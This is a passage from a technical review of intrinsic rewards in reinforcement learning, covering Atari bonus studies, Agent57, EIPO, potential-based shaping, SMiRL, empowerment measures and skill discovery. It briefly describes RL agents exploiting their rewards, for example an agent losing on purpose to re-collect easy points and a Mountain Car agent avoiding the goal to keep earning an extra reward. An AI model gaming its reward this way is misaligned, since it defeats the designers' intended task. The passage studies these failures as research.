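| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 10 | Finds the chest and keeps returning to it |
| 2 | 40 | 21 | 10 | Finds the chest, then abandons it for the lights |

Any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 works here. But if the chest held only 1.5 points, the agent would need a weight above 0.1 to find it and a weight below 0.05 to go back for it. No fixed weight would do both, so the weight would have to start above 0.1 and later fall below 0.05.

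The lights cause trouble because their intrinsic reward never fades. If it did, the right corridor would end up worth 1 point and the agent would return to the chest whatever the intrinsic reward's weight. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends intrinsic rewards that fade to zero, because a lasting reward can bias the trained policy away from the best policy.

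*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar test. The agent earned a point for every step it spent at a spot near the top of a map, while dots appeared in new places along a corridor at the bottom. The dots distracted agents that had an RND bonus, and those agents scored lower than agents trained on the score alone.

### Bonuses across the Atari suite

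Researchers had usually tuned novelty bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gains carried over to 60 Atari games. They trained the same agent, Rainbow (an improved version of DQN), with each of four bonuses: RND, ICM, and pseudo-counts from two density models, CTS and PixelCNN. The main baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. The best weights on *Montezuma's Revenge* ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for PixelCNN, so a good weight for one bonus doesn't predict a good weight for another.

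After 200 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with RND or either kind of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than agents with ε-greedy exploration. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. In the six other hard-exploration games, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, and in *Gravitar* the ε-greedy agent did clearly better. Across the whole suite, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them. The scores below, taken after 50 million frames, show how much the effect varied.

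| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS pseudo-counts | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| *Robotank* | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 | 60.5 |

Only NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights instead of using a bonus, improved on ε-greedy exploration across the suite. Training for a billion frames didn't help the bonus methods in the hard games, except for RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

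The weights may have been too large for easier games. Taïga and colleagues tested this by retuning RND and CTS on five other games, most of them easy to explore. Scores rose in those games but not in other easy ones. However, the best weight in each search was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make bonuses redundant because it stores its experience and replays important moments more often. But Chen and colleagues also found little overall benefit from a bonus with PPO, a learning algorithm that doesn't store experience for replay. Over 61 Atari games, an agent with an RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on the score alone.

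### Separate estimates for the two rewards

A reinforcement learning agent usually estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, which is called the situation's value. Burda and colleagues had their RND agent estimate the value of each reward separately and add the results:

V = V_task + V_intrinsic

The agent can then keep counting intrinsic reward past "game over", but it has to stop counting the task reward there. Otherwise it could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and do it again.

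The two estimates can also use different discount factors. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and 61% with 0.999. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but raising it for the intrinsic reward as well made them worse. Separate estimates had no benefit on their own, since a single estimate did slightly better when both rewards stopped at "game over" and had the same discount factor.

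This method keeps the balance between the two rewards fixed, which has a drawback. Once the agents had collected every task reward they could reliably get, they often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments keep earning a novelty reward because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

### Thirty-two policies and a bandit

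Never Give Up trained 32 policies with different weights on the intrinsic reward but collected the same amount of experience with each. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a bandit that chooses a policy for each episode, using the game score as feedback. Each policy has its own weight and discount factor. The bandit uses only the last 160 episodes because a policy's score changes as the policy learns, and it makes half of its choices at random during training. Hugessen and colleagues' bandit, by contrast, needs no score because its feedback is a change in entropy.

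Never Give Up used one network to learn all 32 policies, which caused problems when their goals conflicted. Badia and colleagues showed this in an empty 15×15 room with a coin in a random square. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. If each new square earns a weighted bonus of 0.01, an agent that takes a coin ten steps away gets about 1.1 in total, while one that avoids the coin can get almost 2. The most exploratory policy should therefore avoid the coin, while the policy that gives the bonus zero weight should go straight to it. As the researchers increased the largest weight, the zero-weight policy began to fail.

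Agent57 uses a separate network for each reward. In theory this optimizes the same sum, but each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. The zero-weight policy then performed much better at large weights. In *Surround*, where a player can wander through new positions instead of trapping the opponent, the change raised the agent's score from a random player's level to nearly the best possible.

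The table compares agents on 57 Atari games. Never Give Up builds on R2D2, which has no intrinsic reward. The capped average gives each game's score as a percentage of the human benchmark and counts anything above 100% as 100%.

| Agent | Intrinsic reward | Bandit | Games above human level | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, with the same training loss as Agent57 | No | No | 52 | 94.2% |
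| R2D2 with a bandit | No | Yes, for the discount factor | 54 | 96.9% |
| Never Give Up | Yes | No | 51 | 95.1% |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes, for the weight and discount factor | 57 | 100% |

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. Only part of the improvement came from weighting novelty, since the bandit also helped an agent with no intrinsic reward. *Skiing*, the last game in which Agent57 beat the benchmark, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. Success there depended mainly on a very high discount factor, because the game gives its reward only at the end of the run.

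The best weight depended on the game. In *Hero*, a large weight generally worked best throughout training. In *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, Agent57 started with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that put more weight on the score. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that uses the same kind of bandit with 16 policies. The bandit's settings didn't seem to matter much.

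### Seeking novelty only when it costs no points

Agent57 tries out weights from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance continuously. It aims for the policy with the highest combined reward among those that also achieve the best possible score:

maximize J_task+intrinsic(π), subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

J is the expected return from each kind of reward. Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and uses it for comparison. The first policy, called the mixed policy, learns from this reward:

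(1 + α) r_task + r_intrinsic

α rises, giving points more weight, when the mixed policy scores less than the score-only policy, and falls when it scores more. For example, if α is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the score-only policy earns 10 points while the mixed policy earns 6, α rises by 0.1 × 4, to 0.9. In the two-corridor example with λ at 2, the mixed policy would go back to the chest once α passed 1.22. Before either policy has found the chest, their scores are equal and α doesn't change, so the agent still depends on its intrinsic reward to find the chest.

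EIPO with an RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of outscoring an agent trained on the score alone, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RND. It also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version of RND that shifted weight from exploration towards the score on a fixed schedule. In games where RND already beat score-only training, EIPO's average was similar to that of the best RND version, so it improved overall results without losing RND's advantage in those games.

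EIPO also did better than RND in a few games where RND's weight was tuned separately for each game. No single weight worked well in all of them. Making the two rewards about equal in size helped RND in *James Bond* but hurt it in *Yars' Revenge*. In most games α rose during training, as one would expect if exploration matters most at the start. In *Carnival* α fell near the end, at the same time as the score jumped. A schedule that only reduces exploration could not have made that change.

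EIPO's gains were less consistent when the researchers used ICM instead of RND as the intrinsic reward and kept the same settings. EIPO may therefore replace tuning for each game with some tuning for each intrinsic reward.

### A weight for each state

EIPO applies the same balance everywhere in a game. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight depend on the agent's state s:

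r = r_task + α β(s) r_intrinsic

Here α is a fixed number, and a small network learns β(s). Training increases the correlation between the weighted intrinsic reward and the task reward the agent later collects. If two doors are equally unfamiliar but only the left one tends to lead to points, the network learns to give more weight to novelty at the left door. In MiniGrid tasks with rare rewards, agents using this method with ICM learned faster and more steadily than agents with a fixed weight.

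The correlation can't help until the agent has found some task reward. Before then, every return is zero, so there is nothing to correlate with, and a second training term keeps β(s) near its default value. The method is therefore better suited to improving a route that sometimes succeeds than to finding the first successful one.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find how the weight should change during training, which it says earlier work on intrinsic rewards had not fully answered. The evidence so far favors weights that respond to the score over fixed ones but doesn't identify a best method. Chen and colleagues' main baselines were versions of RND, not Agent57, and Nguyen and Nguyen's results come from small grid worlds. Mhammedi and Cohan avoid the weighting question by using novelty to find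 good routes but not to reward the policy that learns from them.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping changes the form of the extra reward so that it can't alter which policy is best. The designer gives each state a potential φ(s), a number for how desirable it is, and the agent is rewarded for changes in potential:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a room with a noisy television has a potential of 5, every other room has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. The agent gains 4.95 for entering the room and loses 0.05 for each further step there. If it stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 4.95. If it leaves, it loses the remainder at once, so the visit yields no net reward in either case.

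A potential that depends only on the current state can't measure novelty, which depends on what the agent has seen before. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) therefore uses a potential that depends on the agent's whole history. The paper proves that if this potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy for the combined reward eventually becomes almost as good at the task as the best possible policy. This is because the potential's remaining rise eventually becomes too small during training to make a much worse policy look better.

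They demonstrated this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, and γ was 0.9. After the agent has tried 30 levers, pulling an old one changes the reward by 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3, and pulling a new one changes it by 0.9 × 31 − 30 = −2.1, so the agent does better to try a new lever. Once it has tried all 100, every pull changes the reward by −10, so the potential no longer affects the choice. Agents with this reward tried more levers than agents without it, then settled on the right one. Agents given a bonus for varied recent choices kept switching between the right lever and others.

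A second test used Mountain Car, in which a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Each step costs a point until the car reaches a flag. Lidayan and colleagues tried three extra rewards:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | Learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the extra reward |
| Shaping, with current distance as the potential | Did no harm but didn't help learning |
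| Shaping, with the greatest distance so far as the potential | Learned to reach the flag sooner |

Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but the second row shows that it doesn't ensure the agent finds that policy any faster. Someone still has to choose a useful potential, and these tests are much simpler than an Atari game.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how to convert many existing intrinsic rewards into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Its follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), reports that the conversion stopped agents from exploiting the intrinsic reward and sometimes sped up training. Lidayan and colleagues object that it cancels each episode's intrinsic rewards at the last step, even though what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode.

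### Adding a reward for avoiding surprise

Berseth and colleagues also added SMiRL's reward to a task reward:

r = r_task + α log p(s)

The weight α was chosen to make the task reward and SMiRL's reward similar in size. In *Tetris* and TakeCover, a VizDoom game about dodging fireballs, agents learned faster with SMiRL's reward added, while novelty bonuses generally made them perform much worse. The benefit was larger in two harder tasks, DefendTheLine, which rewarded survival time, and Walk, in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. In these tasks, agents learned much faster and died or fell much less often. Making the VizDoom games harder also widened SMiRL's lead over the other methods.

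Accidents hurt performance in all four tasks, and they are surprising. In *Tetris*, SMiRL's reward falls as the board fills up, well before the agent is penalized for losing. Lidayan and colleagues explain the benefit as correcting an untrained agent's misjudgments. A penalty for surprise helps an agent that is too optimistic about risky places, while a novelty bonus helps one that undervalues information.

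For Walk, Berseth and colleagues also tried adding eight recordings of walking to the agent's record of past states before training. This made walking familiar from the start, and the agent learned even faster and fell less.

The SMiRL paper suggests, but does not test, that penalizing surprise might also limit the harm from a badly specified task reward, because an agent that exploits a mistake in the reward will probably behave in unusual ways. However, SMiRL measures surprise against the agent's own record of the episode, so an exploit that the agent repeats soon becomes familiar and the penalty shrinks. Recordings of acceptable behavior, like those used in Walk, might keep the penalty in place for longer.

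## Do intrinsic objectives track game score or human play?

In most of the studies so far, researchers trained an agent on an intrinsic reward and then observed its behavior. This takes a lot of computing time, and a poor result may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Some researchers instead record agents or people playing, calculate several intrinsic objectives from the recordings, and check which ones correlate with game score or similarity to human play. The main comparisons cover state entropy, information gain and empowerment.

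### Empowerment in a small grid

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available. Empowerment turns this preference into a number. For one step from state s, it is

E(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is the next state as the agent senses it. The part in brackets is their mutual information, so empowerment increases with both variety (a high first entropy) and predictability (a low second entropy). The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do from this state, even if it never does it.

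Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and walking into a wall leaves it in place. All entropies in the table are in bits.

| Position | Variety of next cells | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, 5 cells within reach | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Corner, 3 cells within reach | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Dead end, 2 cells within reach | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
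| Ice, where every action leads to one of 5 cells at random | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

Without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In a 10×10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. An agent that prefers high values would leave the dead ends for well-connected parts of the maze. But with a horizon of 100 steps, it could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so empowerment would be 6.64 bits everywhere and the agent would have no reason to prefer any position.

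The result also depends on what the agent can sense. In an empty grid with a pushable box in the middle, an agent that senses the box's position has the highest empowerment near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent senses only its own position, empowerment is the same everywhere, even though its pushes have the same effects.

Salge and colleagues stress that they didn't design empowerment for exploration. An agent in a state with high empowerment can have no incentive to leave, even if it knows little about the rest of the world. They therefore see empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

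### Calculating every objective from one set of recordings

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) recorded seven agents playing *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One agent did nothing, one pressed buttons at random, and one learned from the score with the algorithm PPO. The other four used ICM or RND, each with and without the score. All but the two ICM agents also played a *Minecraft* task in which the player collects wood. The 26 pairs of agent and game total 2.1 billion steps.

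The researchers first made the frames coarser, much as in Go-Explore. They converted each one to gray, shrank it to 8×8 pixels and reduced each pixel to one of four brightness levels. Then they counted how often each image and action led to each next image, and calculated all three objectives from these counts:

- **Input entropy** is state entropy with the coarse images as the states.
- **Information gain** measures how much the recording narrows a belief about which image follows each combination of image and action. The belief starts with equal weight on every possible next image.
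- **Empowerment** is the mutual information between an action and the next image, given the current one.

This version of empowerment leaves out the maximum in the formula above and uses the actions the agent took. An agent on open floor that always walks north has 2.32 bits of empowerment by Salge and colleagues' definition and 0 by this one. Matusch and colleagues describe the difference as having many options versus using them.

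To measure resemblance to people, they took existing recordings of human players, about 250,000 frames for each Atari game and 460,000 for *Minecraft*, and made them coarse in the same way. Human similarity is the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw. If the people saw images A to D and the agent saw C to H, they share two images out of eight, and the similarity is 0.25.

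### What the recordings showed

The table gives the correlations across all 26 pairs. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Game score | 0.67 | 1.00 |

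All three objectives correlated more strongly with human similarity than with the game score. Entropy and information gain also correlated more strongly with human similarity than the score did, while empowerment correlated with it about as strongly as the score did. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for designing agents that behave like people. They also suggest combining empowerment with either entropy or information gain, since those two correlated with each other at 0.95 and less strongly with empowerment.

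The averages hide large differences between games. Information gain is missing from the next table because it mostly follows entropy.

| Game | Entropy and score | Empowerment and score | Entropy and human similarity | Empowerment and human similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
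| *Minecraft* | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine and shoots sharks, most useful actions lead to points, and the PPO agent had the highest empowerment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ICM agent trained without the score had the highest empowerment but scored almost nothing. The RND agent trained with the score scored far higher than any other agent in that game, but its empowerment was 0.137, barely above the random agent's 0.133.

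With only five or seven agents per game, one unusual agent can produce a high correlation. The agent that did nothing has this effect because it scored lowest on nearly every measure. In *Minecraft*, the other four agents had nearly identical scores, so the correlation of 0.98 between entropy and score comes almost entirely from the idle agent. Without that agent, the correlation between entropy and human similarity, recalculated from the published values, falls to 0.80 in *Breakout*, 0.62 in *Seaquest* and 0.05 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, entropy may do little more than distinguish the idle agent from the others.

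### How much depends on the formulas

The result for information gain depends on a choice about repeated events. In the usual calculation, the belief grows firmer each time the agent sees the same transition. Matusch and colleagues counted each distinct transition only once, on the grounds that these games are nearly deterministic: in over 80% of cases, an image and an action led to only one next image. With the usual calculation, the correlations are negative:

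| Way of counting transitions | Correlation with game score | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Every occurrence (the usual calculation) | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Each distinct transition once | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Logarithm of the number of occurrences | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Counting each transition once is reasonable in a nearly deterministic game. But the researchers also say they found it "more effective", so they may have picked it partly because it gave better correlations. If so, the positive result is weaker evidence for information gain in general than for versions that give little weight to repetition.

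Empowerment has its own estimation problem. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and pressing either one opens a curtain on a random picture. The agent presses each button once and sees two different pictures. Based on these counts, each button leads to its own picture, so the estimated empowerment is 1 bit, although the true value is 0. More presses would correct the error, but many images in a long recording occur only a few times.

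Both this study and the Crafter study below also measure empowerment over a single step, which can miss effects that depend on several actions. Belikov gives an example with two button presses. The screen stays blank after the first press, then shows 1 if the two presses differed and 0 if they matched. If the agent presses at random and doesn't remember its first press, neither press alone predicts the result, so both one-step values are 0. The two presses together determine the result, so the two-step value is 1 bit. A key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is a little like the first press, since most of its value appears later, at a door. That may be one reason one-step empowerment didn't correlate with the score in that game.

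Human similarity is the crudest of the measures. It ignores the order of the images, how long the player spent on each and which buttons the player pressed, so an agent that wanders aimlessly through a room can match a person who crosses it to fetch a key. No agent's similarity exceeded 0.035, partly because of the amount of data. Each Atari agent played 100 million frames, 400 times as many as the people did. If the people saw 200,000 distinct images and an agent saw 5 million, including all of theirs, its similarity would still be only 0.04. It is also unknown what instructions the human players received, so they may have been chasing points or just looking around.

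Matusch and colleagues repeated the comparison with another similarity measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between probability distributions. Entropy's correlation with human similarity fell to 0.77 and information gain's to 0.67, while empowerment's stayed at 0.66. The score's correlation fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.26. The finding that intrinsic objectives follow human play more closely than the score does therefore holds under both measures, but the ranking among the three objectives is less secure.

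### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents more directly by having them play the same game, a slightly simplified version of Crafter with longer days and without five of the most advanced actions. The human players were 24 adults at a university and 26 children aged 8 to 12 at a museum. A short video explained the buttons but gave no goals, and the screen showed no score. Each person could play for up to 20 minutes.

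The researchers trained three types of agent for a million steps each, with 13 runs per type. NovelD agents, which used RND to measure novelty, received an intrinsic reward at the boundary between familiar and new regions. APT agents received an intrinsic reward for state entropy. The third type received a task reward for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. Random agents served as a baseline.

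Five scores measured exploration. Four concerned achievements: the average share unlocked per episode, the share unlocked over all episodes, and how broadly and how deeply the player progressed through the achievement tree. The fifth was the share of the map visited. Adults beat the NovelD and APT agents on all five, and the agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar results. The agents trained on achievements did about as well as adults on the average share unlocked per episode, which closely resembles their reward.

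The researchers described each state by what the player was facing, what they were carrying and whether their health, food, water or energy had just gone up. They left out plain movement. They then calculated entropy over all the states a player had visited. For empowerment, they used Salge and colleagues' definition, with the maximum, and summed it over all states. If a player had never tried an action in some state, the researchers assumed that it could lead anywhere, so untried actions added little to empowerment.

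Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment also had higher achievement scores. Information gain was not consistently related to achievement. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. They also cite a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues in which people playing *Little Alchemy*, a game about combining elements into new ones, seemed to favor combinations that would open up more possibilities later.

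The link with achievements comes partly from how the measures are defined. Collecting wood is an achievement, and it also puts the player into new states, such as facing a tree or water with one piece of wood. Players who unlock more achievements therefore tend to have higher entropy, whatever their motivation. About three-quarters of the children and half of the adults had also played *Minecraft*, where cutting down a tree is a sensible first move, so they may have been following a plan they learned there.

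Some players talked to themselves. Among the ten children who did so often enough to analyze, those who voiced goals more often ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. None of the three objectives measures whether a player has a goal. The researchers acknowledge that ten children are too few to settle whether having goals helps players unlock achievements.

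### Why entropy levels off while empowerment keeps rising

In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly at first and then leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that an agent might do best to seek variety early in exploration and control later, but they did not train an agent to do this.

The formulas alone could produce much of this pattern, because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of states and total empowerment is a sum over them. For example, if a player visits N states equally often and has 1 bit of empowerment in each, entropy is log₂ N bits and total empowerment is N bits.

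| States visited | Entropy (bits) | Total empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 40 |
| 80 | 6.32 | 80 |

If this player finds new states at a constant rate, entropy flattens and total empowerment rises linearly, even though the player's behavior hasn't changed. Empowerment per state would be a fairer test of whether players shift from variety to control.

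### The changing result for information gain

Earlier versions of the Crafter study reported different results. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a 2023 workshop abstract by Du, Kosoy and colleagues, found that people's exploration correlated significantly with all three objectives, including information gain, and that the agents' exploration did not. A reworded version from the same year kept the result for people but reported that the agents' success also tracked entropy and empowerment. By 2025, the study no longer reported a link between information gain and people's exploration.

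The 2025 paper doesn't explain the change, and the abstracts give no formulas to compare. The change may come from how the researchers average information gain. The total information from trying an action n times in the same state is log(1 + n), so the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10. The researchers divide each episode's total by the number of actions in it, then average over episodes.

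Suppose one player takes 10 actions and stops, and every combination of state and action is new. The total is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, and the average is 0.69. Another player takes 100 actions, trying 20 combinations five times each. The total is 20 × log 6 = 35.8, but the average is only 0.36. The second player has learned about five times as much but has about half the average. If the 2023 versions used totals, that difference alone could have made the correlation with exploration positive.

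The results for children fit this explanation. Adults scored higher than children on entropy and empowerment, but the two groups scored the same on information gain, and children were more likely to stop playing early. Changes in how the researchers described states or in which players they included are another possible explanation. Recalculating the totals from the public recordings would show whether the averaging matters.

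### Measuring an objective and training on it

A correlation describes only the recorded behavior, and an agent trained on the objective may find behavior that isn't in the recordings. None of Matusch and colleagues' seven agents had been trained to maximize empowerment, for example, so none had learned to look for an easy source of it. The correlation of 0.66 between empowerment and human similarity therefore doesn't show whether an agent trained to maximize empowerment would exploit such a source. In Belikov's example, a robot with a notebook can earn a high reward by filling the pages with random symbols, because each symbol is a lasting record of the action that produced it.

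Belikov also shows how a reward could correlate with exploration and still fail to encourage it. Some methods estimate mutual information by comparing the state that followed an action with other states drawn from a batch of recent experience. The resulting reward combines the variety of states in the whole batch with the predictability of the next state. A more varied batch gives a higher value, so the measure can rise with exploration. But every step in the batch gets the same credit for variety, so an action gets no extra reward for leading somewhere new. The agent can improve its reward only through predictability, so it may end up visiting a few easily predicted states. Belikov's argument is theoretical and was not tested experimentally.

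The Crafter agents provide some evidence that maximizing an objective can go wrong. APT rewarded agents for state entropy, yet they finished with lower entropy than both NovelD agents and the agents trained on achievements. This may be because APT measures entropy in an abstract representation of the game, while the researchers measured it over what the player was facing and carrying. An agent can create a lot of variety in one and very little in the other. Or APT may have learned poorly in a million steps. In either case, we can't conclude from the agents' low entropy that entropy is a bad objective to train on, or from people's high entropy that it is a good one.

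### Predicting people's next choices

A more demanding test is to build a model of a player with each kind of intrinsic reward and see which model best predicts what people do next. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 57 people. Participants moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing one of three disks under each picture. They knew that the network contained three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and they had to reach a goal five times, but each person could find only one of the three. The network had a region of 50 pictures where most choices led to another picture at random.

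People kept returning to the random region. Those who had found the 2-franc goal searched for as long in later rounds as in earlier ones. Even some who had found the 4-franc goal, and so had nothing better to look for, spent time there. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 could draw the whole route to the goal afterwards.

The researchers fitted four models to the choices of two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. One model was rewarded for novelty (how rarely a picture had appeared), one for surprise (here, how unexpected a picture was given the previous picture and choice), and one for information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty model fitted most people best, with information gain second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

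This experiment could separate novelty from information gain because the two differ in the random region, which keeps producing rare pictures long after there is nothing left to learn about how it works. In Matusch and colleagues' recordings, entropy and information gain rose together too closely for any correlation with human play to distinguish them. The evidence from the pictures favors entropy, since an agent that seeks rarely seen states spreads its visits more widely.

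The models have about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard them as summaries of behavior more than theories of how people think. The participants were looking for money, unlike in free play in Crafter. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test empowerment as a reward, so it is unclear whether a wish for control would have predicted people's choices better.

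## Which objective gathers the most useful experience?

An agent that explores without a score still records what it did and what followed, and that record can help when someone later gives the agent a task. Two studies from late 2026 compare intrinsic rewards on this basis. Keller and colleagues trained agents on 24 rewards and tested how well each agent's experience prepared it for tasks. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett worked out what an agent would learn if it maximized its reward perfectly.

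### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Differences between learning algorithms can hide differences between rewards, which may partly explain the conflicting *Freeway* results. Keller and colleagues therefore built all 24 rewards into the same agent, DreamerV3. It learns a world model, a network that summarizes what the agent has seen and predicts the result of each action. The agent trains its policies on 15-step sequences simulated with this model.

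Each agent had two policies. The exploration policy acted in the environment and learned only from the intrinsic reward. The task policy learned inside the world model, using a network that predicted the task reward. The agent recorded task rewards while exploring, but they did not influence the exploration policy or the world model. An intrinsic reward could therefore affect the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

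The researchers also tried three ways of training the world model. The standard way is to reconstruct what the agent observed, such as the screen image. The other two instead match the model's internal state to a compressed version of either the current observation or the next one.

| Family | Rewards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | ICM, RND, Never Give Up, ensemble disagreement, CIG, C-TeC, learning progress |
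| Entropy | 4 | APT, Proto-RL |
| Competency | 11 | Four based on empowerment, seven based on skill discovery |

None of the 24 rewards penalizes surprise or comes from a contest between policies, so the results don't indicate how SMiRL, asymmetric self-play or Adversarial Surprise would rank. The families also overlap. Never Give Up is in the curiosity family because it uses RND, but its episodic half resembles APT, an entropy reward.

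### Skills that an observer can tell apart

In skill discovery, a single policy network learns many behaviors. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy along with the state. A second network, the discriminator, receives only the state and predicts z. The policy gets a higher reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns to take the agent to different states for different skills.

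Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a version known as DIAYN, with the reward

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. Keller and colleagues used 50 equally likely skills, so p(z) was 0.02.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward (bits) |
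|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 |
| 0.02 (a blind guess) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 5.64 |

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) converts the average reward, measured in bits, into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to that power. An average of 3 bits means the agent has about eight distinct skills, even if the network was given 50 numbers.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. This pushes the skills apart, because random actions near another skill's states would make the two harder for the discriminator to distinguish. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the skills are easy to recognize, so their training avoids much of the instability of a contest like Alice and Bob's. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned how often to draw each skill, but it soon drew only a handful of them and the rest stopped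 improving. DIAYN avoids this by drawing every skill with equal probability.

Without any task reward, DIAYN agents learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and solve Mountain Car in several ways. Starting from the best of these skills sped up later learning on three simulated robots, although Eysenbach and colleagues did not count the steps used to discover the skills.

A skill can be easy to recognize without being useful. An agent could earn the full 5.64 bits by standing on 50 different floor tiles in one room and never leaving it. *METRA* (2023) addresses this by measuring distance in time. It gives each state a position φ(s) such that one step can change the position by at most 1, and it makes each skill z a direction:

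r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If φ matched an ordinary map and z pointed east, ten steps east would earn up to 10, while pacing back and forth would earn nothing in total. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) uses the same reward in a simpler method called contrastive successor features, one of the seven methods Keller and colleagues tested.

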